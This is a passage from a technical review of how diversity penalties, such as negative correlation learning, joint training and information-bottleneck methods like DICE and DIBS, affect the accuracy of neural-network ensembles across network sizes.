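| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% | 13.56 |
| MobileNet V3-small | 5 | 67.43% | 57.34% | 10.09 |
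| MobileViT | 3 | 61.29% | 54.69% | 6.60 |

Joint training did worse every time, by 4 to 14 percentage points. An older explanation was that joint training gives all members the same gradient, so nothing makes them differ. Jeffares and colleagues point out that the gradients are the same only when the ensemble averages scores. When it averages probabilities, the gradients differ between members, but joint training still does badly.

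### Learner collusion

Their own explanation is learner collusion, their term for members shifting their outputs in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average. Two members that both predict 10 could instead predict −90 and 110, which leaves the joint loss unchanged but raises the diversity gap from 0 to 10,000. Such an ensemble looks diverse but is really one prediction split into parts, without the separate errors that make averaging useful on new data.

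Jeffares and colleagues looked for three signs of this in ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks. They used four regression data sets, on chemical accumulation in organisms, weather, Facebook posts and the shellfish abalone, and raised β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

If members inflate their diversity, the diversity gap should become far too large for the task. On test data, the gap stayed low for most values of β, then rose sharply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. In those cases, the members were further from one another than the ensemble was from the truth.

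The simplest form of collusion is a constant shift, where one member might predict 5 too high on every input and another 5 too low. Their disagreement then provides no information about any particular input. To measure this, the researchers subtracted from each member's predictions its average difference from the ensemble mean, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged. At β = 1, this typically removed about half of the diversity. The other half could be genuine, or it could consist of shifts that vary from input to input, which this test cannot detect.

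Members whose errors cancel should depend on one another. The researchers deleted a random 20%, 40% or 60% of the members after training and repeated this 100 times for each ensemble. Deleting members raised the error sharply near β = 1 but changed it little at lower values. This matters in practice because an independently trained ensemble can keep working after it loses a member.

The sudden change near 1 has a mathematical counterpart. For squared error, training with penalty strength β is equivalent to training each member alone on a shifted target,

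y − α(f̄ − y), with β = 1 − 1/(1 + α)².

If the ensemble's prediction is 0.5 too high, each member's target is set α × 0.5 too low to compensate. α is 1 at β = 0.75, 2.2 at 0.9, and 9 at 0.99. It grows without limit as β approaches 1, so even small ensemble errors then produce very large corrections.

All three tests use regression, whereas the ImageNet failures are in classification, so the link between them is indirect. Inflated diversity also does not always raise test error. On the Facebook data, diversity grew as it did elsewhere, but the ensemble's test error hardly changed. The evidence for classifiers comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where joint training left a larger difference between training loss and test loss than independent training did. Accuracy there was lowest at β = 1, and most of the decline came close to that value. Ensembles of small convolutional networks had their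 lowest test loss at a β between 0 and 1.

Jeffares and colleagues also tried to prevent collusion by leaving out a random share of the members in every training batch, so that no member's shift would reliably cancel another's. Diversity fell, but accuracy did not improve. Each member missed part of the training data, much as in bagging, and was weaker as a result.

### Disputes over the cause, and a proposed fix

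Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) point out a gap in the collusion account in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*. If the combined prediction stays the same, any increase in diversity raises the average member loss by exactly as much. At β = 1 these changes cancel, so the joint loss allows collusion but does not reward it, and something else must push members apart.

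Their evidence comes from decoding speech from magnetic recordings of the brain. One network reads several recordings of the same sound, and the researchers average its scores before computing the loss, as joint training does with the scores of separate members. Averaging before the loss did best in six of seven settings. When the network identified speech sounds from 100 recordings each, it reached 64.1% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes), against 11.3% when they trained it on single recordings and averaged its probabilities afterwards. In the seventh setting, where a participant imagined saying digits, single-recording training did better, with 52.6% against 41.8%.

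This shows that a loss on an average can produce differences that carry over to new data. It is a weaker test of collusion, because the same weights process every recording, so the network cannot add 5 to its predictions in one role and subtract 5 in another, as separate members can.

In *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026) blame a different mechanism. When an ensemble averages probabilities, joint training scales each member's gradient on an example by that member's share of the total probability given to the correct answer. If three members give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, their shares are 90%, 9% and 1%, so the member that does worst on the example learns almost nothing from it. Independent training would weight the three members' gradients equally. Lin and colleagues call this problem responsibility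 starvation and prove that the correcting gradient can vanish as a member settles into the wrong role.

They observed it in ensembles of eight adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed language model. After joint training with Llama 3.2-3B, one adapter had a share below 1% on three quarters of the 10,042 test questions.

Their remedy is to keep a small weight on the members' own losses. With β = 0.9, no adapter's share of the signal can fall below 0.1/8, or 1.25%. On all four language models they tried, this gave a lower ensemble loss on held-out questions than joint training, and a substantially lower one on three, though joint training is easier to beat than independent training. Jeffares and colleagues had already used the same formula to move between independent and joint training, so the new part is the recommendation and the argument for it.

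If collusion is the problem, the ensemble should fit the training set well but fail on new inputs, whereas starvation should prevent a good fit even to the training set. With adapters on the model Qwen3-4B, Lin and colleagues found that β = 1 had the highest ensemble loss of six strengths even on the training set, which favours starvation. On the CIFAR photographs, joint training was slow at first but eventually reached a low training loss, and it still did worse on test data, which starvation alone does not explain. Both explanations start from the fact that the joint loss determines the combined prediction but not how the members divide it. Both failures may occur, depending on the networks and how long they train.

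### Recent uses of negative correlation learning

Negative correlation learning is still used, mostly on small problems. *Self-Error Adjustment* (Zou, 2025) compared it with other methods on 15 data sets of 74 to 8,192 examples, using small networks. Negative correlation learning beat bagging on 13 of them. This is encouraging but not decisive, because bagging withholds some of the data from each network. Networks trained independently on the full data would have been harder to beat.

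Zou also derived a tighter limit on β, (2M − 1)/(2(M − 1)), by requiring that training reduce the ensemble's error. For five members, the limit is 1.125. It is still above 1 because the derivation, like Brown's, adjusts one member at a time. Zou's loss had the lowest error on all 15 data sets. It allows a wider range of strengths, and the highest corresponds to β of about 1.11 for five members. Part of its advantage may come from having 21 strengths to choose from, against 11 for negative correlation learning.

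Other recent work keeps the penalty but avoids training all members at once. *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination* (2026) uses a negative-correlation term to weight finished forecasts. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies the penalty to language modelling and trains the members one after another, because joint training can collapse. A finished member can no longer shift to offset a later one, so at least the mutual form of collusion cannot arise.

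## Information-bottleneck penalties on the members' features

A penalty on predictions pushes members towards different answers, whereas a penalty on features pushes them only to reach their answers for different reasons. One network might recognise cats mainly by the shape of their ears and another mainly by the texture of their fur. Both would classify a clear photograph correctly, but cropping out the ears would mislead only the first. Nobody specifies which cues each network uses. The penalty compares the features the networks compute on the way to their scores, and it is high when one network's features contain too much information about the other's.

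Rame and Cord's DICE uses an information bottleneck to limit what each member keeps about the input. It also penalizes conditional redundancy, which is the information that members share beyond the label.

### A bottleneck for one network

Write X for the input, Y for its label and Z for the features that a network computes from X. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000, favours features that keep information about the label and discard everything else about the input:

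loss = c × I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y),

where c sets how strongly to compress. A classifier needs very little information. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, so a label carries log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, while one of its photographs, at 32 by 32 pixels, takes up 24,576 bits uncompressed.

Suppose a network's features record whether an animal is a cat or a dog (1 bit) and whether the photograph was taken indoors (1 bit). Then I(X;Z) is 2 bits, and the bottleneck penalises the useful bit as well as the useless one, relying on the term −I(Z;Y) to win the useful one back. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, penalises only the excess, which is what the features keep about the input beyond the label:

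loss = I(X;Z | Y) − γ × I(Z;Y), where I(X;Z | Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

In the example, the excess is 1 bit. Substituting the second equation into the first gives I(X;Z) − (γ + 1) × I(Z;Y), so the two bottlenecks are the same objective with different weights. The advantage of Fischer's form is that its target is always zero excess, when there is nothing left to discard, whereas the ideal value of I(X;Z) depends on the data set.

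Developers cannot compute these quantities exactly for a deep network, so they have to use bounds. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi and Fischer, 2016) made the original bottleneck trainable by adding noise to the features. For each image, the encoder (the part of the network that computes the features) outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, and training draws the features at random from it. The noise blurs small differences between images, which limits how much information the features can hold. The penalty is the KL divergence of each image's Gaussian from a reference distribution. Averaged over the data, it is an upper bound on the true information, so a low penalty guarantees that the features hold little information about the image.

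*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out that the conditional version differs only in using a separate reference for each class. Suppose a single feature has a variance of 1 and a mean of around 3 for cats and −3 for dogs. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared distance between their means. With a single reference at 0, a typical cat incurs a penalty of 4.5. With a reference at 3 for cats, it incurs none, and an unusual cat with a mean of 4 incurs only 0.5. The network can therefore keep the classes far apart without penalty and is penalized only for distinguishing examples of the same class.

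### What two members share beyond the label

The simplest way to extend the bottleneck to two members is to give each its own and add a penalty on the mutual information between their features, I(Z₁;Z₂). This penalises accuracy directly. If each member's features are enough to determine the label, then

I(Z₁;Z₂) = H(Y) + I(Z₁;Z₂ | Y),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label. On CIFAR-100, I(Z₁;Z₂) cannot fall below 6.6 bits unless at least one member loses information about the class. Rame and Cord therefore penalise only the last term, the conditional redundancy.

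The table compares the two quantities for photographs that are equally likely to show a cat or a dog, to be taken indoors or outdoors, and to be taken by day or at night. The animal, place and time are unrelated to one another.

| First member's features record | Second member's features record | Shared bits, I(Z₁;Z₂) | Shared bits beyond the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Animal | 1 | 0 |
| Animal and place | Animal and place | 2 | 1 |
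| Animal and place | Animal and time | 1 | 0 |
| Animal | Place | 0 | 0 |
| Place | Whether the photograph shows an indoor cat or an outdoor dog, as opposed to the reverse | 0 | 1 |

When both members record only the animal, they share 1 bit, all of it about the label. A penalty on I(Z₁;Z₂) would be lower if the second member recorded only the place, but that member would then have to guess the animal. Conditional redundancy is zero in both cases, so only the classification loss distinguishes them, and it is lower when the second member can recognise animals.

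In the last row, neither member can predict the animal better than chance, but the two features together determine it. The members have split one prediction into parts that are useless alone, much as colluding members do under joint training. A penalty on I(Z₁;Z₂) would be zero here, whereas the conditional penalty is 1 bit.

With two classes, once the correct label is known, knowing a member's answer is the same as knowing whether it made an error. The conditional redundancy of two members' answers is therefore also the mutual information between their errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses this correspondence to select already trained language models for an ensemble, without training them to differ. For two members that each err on 20% of both classes, the conditional redundancy is 0.72 bits if their errors are identical, 0.09 bits if they share half of them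 and 0 if the errors are independent.

Members compute their answers from their features, so the answers cannot be more redundant than the features. Removing all conditional redundancy from the features would therefore make the members' errors independent within each class. Their errors could still be correlated over the whole test set if some classes are harder than others. For example, if both members misclassify 10% of cats and 50% of dogs, independently within each class, both are wrong on 13% of a balanced test set. If their errors were independent over the whole set, their overall error rate of 30% would make both wrong on only 9%.

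Even the conditional penalty can reduce accuracy, because members may share good evidence as well as irrelevant background. Suppose the ears identify the animal 90% of the time and the fur 80% of the time, with independent errors, and each member's confidence matches the reliability of its cue. If both members use the ears, their conditional redundancy is 0.47 bits, and each member and the ensemble have a cross-entropy loss of 0.325 nats. If the penalty makes one member switch to the fur, the redundancy falls to zero and that member's loss rises to 0.500, but the loss of the ensemble, which averages the members' scores, falls slightly to 0.315. If the fur is right only 70% of the time, the same switch raises the ensemble's loss to 0.363. The penalty falls by 0.47 bits in both cases, so it doesn't indicate whether the second cue is reliable enough to be worth using.

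### Estimating redundancy with a discriminator

These examples have only a few possible feature values, so it is easy to count how often each pair occurs. Real features consist of many continuous numbers, and their mutual information has to come from an estimate. *MINE* (2018) introduced a way to train a neural network to make one. Mutual information is the KL divergence between two distributions, one for pairs of features as they really occur and the other for pairs matched at random. If p and q stand for these distributions, a formula by Donsker and Varadhan gives

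KL(p ‖ q) = the highest value, over all functions f, of E_p[f] − ln E_q[e^f],

where E_p and E_q are averages over real and random pairs. Any particular f gives a lower bound, and training the network that computes f tightens it.

*CCMI* (2019), whose approach Rame and Cord build on, uses a classifier to estimate mutual information and conditional mutual information. The classifier, called a discriminator, is trained on an equal mix of real and random pairs and outputs the probability w that a pair is real. For an ideal discriminator, the odds w/(1 − w) equal the pair's frequency among real pairs divided by its frequency among random ones. The average logarithm of these odds over real pairs is the mutual information. To get the conditional version, one matches features at random only within a class.

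In the table's second row, both members record the animal and the place, so two features from the same photograph always agree on the place. Features from two different photographs of cats agree on it half the time. An agreeing pair is therefore twice as common among real pairs as among random ones, so the ideal odds are 2 to 1, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the random pairs could come from different classes, only a quarter of them would agree on both animal and place, so the odds would be 4 to 1 and the result would be the unconditional 2 bits.

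Such estimates become unreliable when two variables share a lot of information. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that the variance of estimators like MINE can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no method can establish a high-confidence lower bound much greater than ln N from N samples. Doubling the largest bound a method can establish therefore requires roughly squaring the number of samples.

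Recent work has not removed these difficulties. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) finds that no neural estimator is best everywhere, and that in some settings neural estimators do little better than simpler methods that need much less computation. Abdelaleem (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, is more optimistic about variables whose dependence can be described by a few underlying dimensions, and adds checks that flag unreliable estimates.

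A training penalty does not need an accurate number of bits as long as lowering the estimate also lowers the redundancy. A lower bound does not guarantee this. The estimate can fall because the features have less in common, or because they now share information in a form that the discriminator fails to detect. The bottleneck provides some protection. Two members that process an image separately cannot share more beyond the label than either of them keeps:

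I(Z₁;Z₂ | Y) ≤ I(X;Z₁ | Y).

The right-hand side is the excess that Fischer's bottleneck penalises through an upper bound. Compression therefore limits redundancy even if the discriminator performs badly, and keeps the amount of shared information in the range where estimators work best.

### How DICE trains its members

DICE puts these parts into one loss. Apart from scaling factors, it is

loss = Σᵢ (cross-entropyᵢ + c × compressionᵢ) + δ × Σᵢ﹤ⱼ I(Zᵢ;Zⱼ | Y),

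where compressionᵢ is the KL divergence of an image's Gaussian from its class's Gaussian, and δ is the weight on conditional redundancy. Training repeats the following steps on small batches of labelled images.

1. Each member's encoder turns an image into a Gaussian and draws features from it, and the member's classifier turns those features into class probabilities.
2. The training program computes each member's cross-entropy and compression penalty.
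3. It collects real pairs, which are two members' features for the same image, and mismatched pairs, which are two members' features for different images of the same class. The discriminator also receives the class label and trains to tell the two kinds of pair apart.
4. The members then update their weights to lower their cross-entropy and compression penalties, and to lower the discriminator's odds that the real pairs are real.

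The method is adversarial because the discriminator and the encoders train towards opposite goals. The discriminator has to keep training as the encoders change, or its estimates will describe features the encoders no longer produce. Rame and Cord also limit how extreme the discriminator's odds can become, a technique taken from Song and Ermon, so that a few very confident predictions cannot dominate an update.

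The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of members, so four members form 6 pairs and seven form 21. Comparing only pairs keeps the number of comparisons manageable, but it can miss redundancy among three or more members. Suppose that within a class, one member records whether a photograph was taken indoors or outdoors, another records whether it was taken by day or at night, and a third records whether it is one of the two combinations "indoors by day" and "outdoors by night". None of these features reveals anything about another on its own, but any two of them determine the third.

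All of this extra work happens during training. The finished ensemble does not use the discriminator, so its predictions take about as much computation as those of an ordinary ensemble with the same design.

### Accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-100

Rame and Cord tested DICE mainly on CIFAR photographs. Some of their ensembles combined four ResNet-32s, a 32-layer network with about half a million weights. The four were either separate networks or branches that shared their early layers. The table gives the ensembles' accuracy on CIFAR-100.

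| Ensemble | Independent training | Adaptive diversity promoting | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four branches | 76.78% | 77.21% | 77.51% |
| Four separate networks | 77.38% | n/a | 77.92% |

DICE improves accuracy over independent training by 0.73 points for branches and 0.54 points for separate networks, which removes about 3% and 2% of the errors. Four branches trained with DICE also slightly outperform four separate networks trained independently, although the branches need less computation. Rame and Cord report that five networks trained with DICE match seven trained independently. If an ensemble has to be run many times, using two fewer networks could matter more than a half-point gain in accuracy suggests.

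The lead over adaptive diversity promoting, which separates members' probabilities for the wrong classes, is only 0.30 points, or 30 of the 10,000 test photographs. An accuracy near 77% on that many photographs has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of photographs alone. Testing both methods on the same photographs makes the comparison more precise than that, but a lead this small still needs confirmation on other data.

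The weight on redundancy has to be small. Of the values Rame and Cord tried, δ = 0.2 gave the best ensemble, and they judged that 0.6 produced too much diversity. They also found that training was unstable when they penalised redundancy without compressing the features. The estimation results above suggest that this happens because uncompressed features can share many more bits, which makes the discriminator's estimates vary much more from batch to batch.

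DICE was less well calibrated than the independently trained ensemble after temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a single number to bring confidence closer to accuracy. Rame and Cord measured an expected calibration error of 2.59% for DICE and 1.60% for the independent ensemble. This is somewhat surprising, since Fischer found that the conditional bottleneck improved calibration in single networks. Calibration matters to anyone who uses the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which cases to send to a human.

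Later comparisons raise doubts about these rankings. Adaptive diversity promoting came second to DICE in one comparison, but when *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) retested it on CIFAR-100, it did worse than independent training on clean images. Its accuracy was 71.9%, against 72.6% for independent training, and its calibration error was 12.8%, against 5.5%. On corrupted copies of the images it did better than independent training, with 30.8% accuracy against 30.0% and a calibration error of 3.2% against 5.8%.

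DICE has had less independent scrutiny. *Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles* (2022) compares it with a method that pushes members' features apart by changing how training computes their gradients. The two methods tied with three members of a wider network, and DICE did better with four ResNet-32 members. But the DICE figures came from Rame and Cord's paper because of code availability, so the comparison does not show whether another group can reproduce them. The other method is easier to use because it needs no discriminator.

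CIFAR photographs are tiny, and ResNet-32 is a very small network by current standards. Larger networks may learn many useful cues without a penalty, which would leave less to gain from one, or they may have a wider choice of cues that work almost equally well, which would let ensemble members differ with less loss of accuracy. The CIFAR results don't show which effect is stronger.

### DIBS and separated features

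*DIBS* (Sinha, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2021) also combines a bottleneck with a discriminator, but uses them differently. Its ensemble has one shared encoder followed by several heads. Each head turns the encoder's output into its own Gaussian, draws a set of numbers called a code from it, and makes a prediction. The ensemble returns the most common prediction. The bottleneck compares every code with the same standard Gaussian, whatever the image's class.

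The discriminator receives two codes and gives them a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the heads so that a code scores high when paired with another code from the same head or with a random draw from the standard Gaussian, and low when paired with a code from a different head. The discriminator is trained to do the opposite in two of these cases, scoring codes from different heads high and a code paired with a random draw low. As a result, different heads should place their codes for an image in different regions, while all the codes stay close to the standard Gaussian.

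Moving two heads' codes apart does not necessarily reduce the information they share. Suppose one head's code is always the other's with the signs reversed. Across all images, both codes can follow the same standard Gaussian, and for most images they lie far apart. Yet either code determines the other, so the two heads rely on the same evidence. DICE would penalize everything these codes share beyond the label, if its discriminator detected the relation.

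Sinha and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them on altered digits. The table gives accuracy with the reported spread. ABE is an earlier method that rewards squared distance between heads. In the last row, the networks trained on MNIST and then briefly on photographed house numbers.

| Test | Independent | ABE | DIBS |
|---|---|---|---|
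| Shifted by up to 5 pixels | 76.38 ± 0.70 | 77.53 ± 0.68 | 79.46 ± 0.50 |
| Shifted by up to 10 pixels | 37.84 ± 1.05 | 39.06 ± 0.98 | 41.38 ± 1.00 |
| Rotated by up to 30 degrees | 95.79 ± 0.18 | 94.96 ± 0.18 | 96.36 ± 0.11 |
| Rotated by up to 45 degrees | 87.09 ± 0.31 | 87.82 ± 0.16 | 88.90 ± 0.17 |
| Coloured digits | 97.63 ± 0.49 | 97.61 ± 0.38 | 98.20 ± 0.63 |
| House numbers | 43.11 ± 2.10 | 47.05 ± 1.62 | 50.09 ± 0.97 |

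DIBS has the highest accuracy in every row. It beats independent training by about half a point to 7 points, though its lead on coloured digits is within the spread. ABE alone achieves more than half of the gain on house numbers, so much of that improvement does not require a discriminator or a bottleneck.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on CIFAR could recognise out-of-distribution data, meaning images from outside CIFAR. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen outside image a higher out-of-distribution score than a randomly chosen CIFAR image. Guessing gives 50%. After training on CIFAR-10, DIBS raised the area from 77.1% to 86.6% on random noise and from 84.6% to 87.6% on pieces of ImageNet photographs. After training on CIFAR-100, DIBS raised it only from 68.9% to 70.1% on the ImageNet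 pieces, and ABE reached 69.9%.

Sinha and colleagues report that DIBS outperformed every method they compared it with on ordinary classification, using data sets as large as Places 2, which has 1.8 million scene photographs, and that its advantage was greater when fewer labelled images were available. Its gains were larger than those of DICE, but the data, networks and baselines differed, so the gains do not show which method is better. DIBS also differs from independent training in having a shared encoder, random codes, a bottleneck and a discriminator, so comparing the two cannot show how much the diversity penalty contributes.

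### Feature penalties without mutual information

Some recent methods avoid estimating mutual information. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) examines a penalty on the covariance between different heads' features, computed directly from each batch. In a test on two-layer heads, requiring the heads' weights to be orthogonal left the heads almost identical in function. Their diversity was 0.015, the same as without the requirement, on a scale where 0 means equivalent features. The covariance penalty raised diversity to 0.52 and improved detection of outside images that closely resemble the training data, with no meaningful loss of accuracy or calibration.

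This penalty is more convenient than DICE's but weaker in principle, because covariance, like correlation, can miss nonlinear dependence. It also does not use the label, so at a high enough weight it could push apart the features that identify the correct class.

That test measures diversity as 1 minus CKA, a similarity index that compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* uses CKA as a penalty on language models and warns that training can satisfy such measures in pathological ways, without producing the intended diversity.

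*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) describes an ensemble whose members belong to a single network and differ in how strongly they use each of its features. A penalty concentrates the use of each feature on a few members, and one setting determines how many. In simulations, changing this setting moved the similarity between members smoothly from one extreme to the other, almost regardless of the size of the ensemble. This makes the amount of diversity easier to choose than with a weight such as δ, whose effect must be found by trial and error. However, members that use different features may still rely on the same information, because a network can compute it in several features. For example, two members could each have their own feature for the shape of a cat's ears, and a photograph with the ears cropped out would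 then mislead them both.

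## What happens to accuracy as the penalty grows

DICE worked best with a small weight on redundancy, and the classifiers that Jeffares and colleagues trained did worst at β = 1. How strong the penalty can be before it reduces an ensemble's accuracy depends mainly on its members' capacity (how complex a function each can fit), which roughly corresponds to their size. With very small networks, a strong penalty can remove more than a third of the ensemble's errors. With the larger networks normally used to classify images, most of the strengths that researchers have tried reduced the ensemble's accuracy or made no clear difference.

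### A comparison of 574 ensembles

The broadest evidence comes from Abe and colleagues, who trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers with the diversity gap, the variance penalty and the two Jensen–Shannon penalties described earlier. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities of four members with the same design, or three on ImageNet. LeNet and ResNet 8 counted as small designs, and the large ones included ResNet 18, DenseNet and WideResNet.

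For each penalty, they tried a range of strengths and compared the resulting ensembles with ordinary ones, counting a difference only if it exceeded two standard errors. Training the members to differ improved 73% of the 86 small-network ensembles. It made 61% of the 134 large-network ensembles less accurate, and some of these did worse than a single network. Another 29% showed no significant difference, and the remaining 10% improved.

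The table breaks these results down by penalty. (For large networks, the counts differ slightly from the overall totals that Abe and colleagues give.)

| Penalty | Small networks: better | Small networks: worse | Large networks: better | Large networks: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity gap | 17 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 3 of 34 | 23 of 34 |
| Variance | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Jensen–Shannon, all members together | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 34 | 17 of 34 |
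| Jensen–Shannon, each member against the others | 10 of 23 | 11 of 23 | 1 of 31 | 18 of 31 |

The choice of penalty matters for small networks. The variance penalty helped every time, while the last penalty in the table did harm about as often as it helped. None of the four penalties worked reliably for large networks.

These percentages depend on which penalty strengths Abe and colleagues tried. A developer would normally test several strengths on held-out data and keep the best, or drop the penalty if none helped. The 61% therefore measures how often a given strength does harm, and a large network might still benefit slightly from a weaker penalty. The threshold for a significant difference may also be too low on CIFAR-10, where Abe and colleagues formed their ordinary ensembles by choosing four networks at a time from the same five. Any two of these ensembles share three networks, so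 they probably vary less than separately trained ones would.

On ImageNet they tested only the diversity gap, with three ResNet 18 networks. They write its strength as γ, which equals −β in the loss they give for this penalty. (A more general formula in the same paper has the opposite sign, which conflicts with their description of the results.)

| Penalty strength β | Accuracy | Change from independent training, in points |
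|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (members pulled together) | 71.37% | −0.12 |
| 0 (independent training) | 71.49% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 71.10% | −0.39 |
| 0.9 | 70.16% | −1.33 |

The loss in accuracy grows faster than the strength of the penalty. In the ImageNet experiments of Jeffares and colleagues, raising β to 1 lowered the accuracy of an ensemble of the same kind of network by 5.36 points, so most of the loss probably happens above 0.9, although that ensemble had five members. Abe and colleagues could not do the repeated runs needed for error bands here, and the difference at −0.1 is small enough to be due to chance.

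In this study, the probabilities did not become more trustworthy to compensate for the lost accuracy. Cross-entropy and calibration error followed the same pattern as accuracy, and so did accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs that differs somewhat from the original. Other designs may behave differently. In the single-network ensembles of *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, changing the diversity setting steadily traded accuracy against calibration.

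Abe and colleagues tested only penalties on predictions, in ensembles that average probabilities. They did not test penalties on features, weights or gradients, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the gains reported for DICE and DIBS. In their review of earlier work on training members to differ, they found significant gains only for small networks or when researchers used additional sources of training data.

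### What the members lose

Ensemble loss equals average member loss minus the diversity gap. In the large-network ensembles, the penalties raised the diversity gap on test images in proportion to their strength, but they raised average member loss by more, so ensemble loss increased. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found a similar result in small language models, where higher member loss cancelled 93% to 106% of the diversity that a full-strength penalty added.

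In some ensembles of ResNet 8, a small network, a penalty that increased diversity also made the members individually more accurate. Abe and colleagues do not explain this result, which doesn't fit the usual account that members lose some individual accuracy while the ensemble benefits.

### How capacity changes the best strength

Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of capacity in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, using the diversity gap with averaged scores and varying β from 0 to 1. In one experiment, they split about 815,000 weights among different numbers of networks and trained them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. A single network with 1,024 hidden units misclassified 10.2% of the test pictures. An ensemble of 256 networks with 4 hidden units each misclassified 16.3% after independent training, but 10.3% at β = 0.95.

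A network with four hidden units is too simple to classify ten kinds of clothing well by itself. The penalty lets 256 of them learn different parts of the task, so together they do nearly as well as the single large network. The penalty's benefit disappeared as the networks grew and their number fell, and with 16 networks of 64 units, β made little difference to accuracy.

Members that each learn part of the task come to depend on each other. With 64 networks of 16 units, the average member loss rose sharply as β approached 1. In the ensemble of 256, joint training gave good accuracy, but it fell quickly when Webb and colleagues left out some members at test time. At β = 0.99, the full ensemble was just as accurate and stayed accurate with more than half of its members removed, so a 1% weight on the members' own losses was enough to prevent most of the dependence.

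The results are different for DenseNets, a much stronger design. Webb and colleagues trained three DenseNet ensembles on CIFAR-100, each needing about the same amount of memory. The table gives their error rates.

| Penalty strength β | 16 members, about 0.1 million weights each | 8 members, about 0.26 million weights each | 4 members, about 0.8 million weights each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 19.9% | 17.8% |
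| 0.5 | 23.5% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| 1 | 29.6% | 25.7% | 22.1% |

At β = 0.5, the penalty helps the smallest members by 1.5 points, makes little difference to the middle ones and hurts the largest by one point. Joint training is worst in every column. The number of members changes along with their size, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects. Another experiment kept the number of members at 16 and used plain convolutional networks with 70,000 to 1.2 million weights. The best β again fell steadily as the networks grew.

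Even at 1.2 million weights, these plain networks still did best with a penalty strength well above 0, whereas DenseNets with about a fifth as many weights did no better with a penalty than without one. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to whether a penalty will help when comparing different designs. How well a member can fit the training data on its own is probably a better guide, since DenseNets use each weight much more effectively.

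Webb and colleagues also describe an early sign that the members are too powerful for joint training. When they trained DenseNets jointly, one member became accurate while the others stayed poor. This can happen with an averaged score because one very confident network can determine the ensemble's answer and leave the rest with little to learn. The member with the lowest error after three passes through the training data always ended up dominant. Comparing the members' errors at that point takes little computation, and a large difference is a reason to consider switching to independent training. Dominance by one member is a different failure from learner collusion, in which the members' shifts cancel out.

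The penalty helps some networks and harms others, with no sharp boundary between them. Abe and colleagues trained ordinary layered networks of four sizes to predict the type of tree cover from a table of forest data. At every penalty strength, the ensemble improved when its networks had two layers of 32 units and got worse when they had eight layers of 1,024 units. With eight layers of 512 units, accuracy first rose and then fell below that of an ordinary ensemble as the penalty grew.

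A similar change appears without any penalty. When Abe and colleagues made the members of ordinary ResNet ensembles wider, the ensembles kept improving. Diversity rose with width up to a point and then fell, after which all further improvement came from better members. With a simpler kind of classifier trained on handwritten digits, they could locate the turning point more exactly, at the size where the classifier first had enough capacity to fit the training data perfectly. Random forests never reached such a point in their tests, and the best forest was also the most diverse. This may be why advice that works for decision trees, such as giving each member less information, often fails for large networks.

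### Which predictions the penalty spreads apart

Abe and colleagues blame the harm to large networks on predictions that are already confident and correct, where disagreement cannot help. A diversity penalty applies to every training example, and a large network gets nearly all of them right. Limiting the penalty to mistakes would require knowing in advance which new inputs the ensemble will get wrong.

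They tested part of this explanation by measuring what they call counterfactual accuracy. For each test image, they used the diversity gap to measure how far a penalty had spread the members' predictions, then fitted a curve relating that spread to an ordinary ensemble's accuracy on the same image. As the penalty grew, ordinary ensembles were right on a growing share of the high-diversity images, and they were right on most of the images where diversity had increased. If the penalty mainly separated members that would otherwise have made the same mistake, ordinary ensembles should have done badly on the images with the most diversity.

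Part of this result is expected. An accurate ensemble gets most images right, so even a penalty that spread predictions at random would mostly affect correct ones. The result still shows that a penalty on all predictions does not concentrate on the mistakes.

The harm that diversity does to confident, correct predictions cannot by itself explain why small networks benefit, since Abe and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNet 8 and random forests. They add that small networks make more uncertain or wrong predictions, on which diversity can help. Suppose a penalty raises the ensemble's loss by 0.02 on every confident, correct prediction and lowers it by 0.05 on every other one. The average loss falls by 0.029 if 30% of the predictions are confident and correct, but rises by 0.006 if 80% are.

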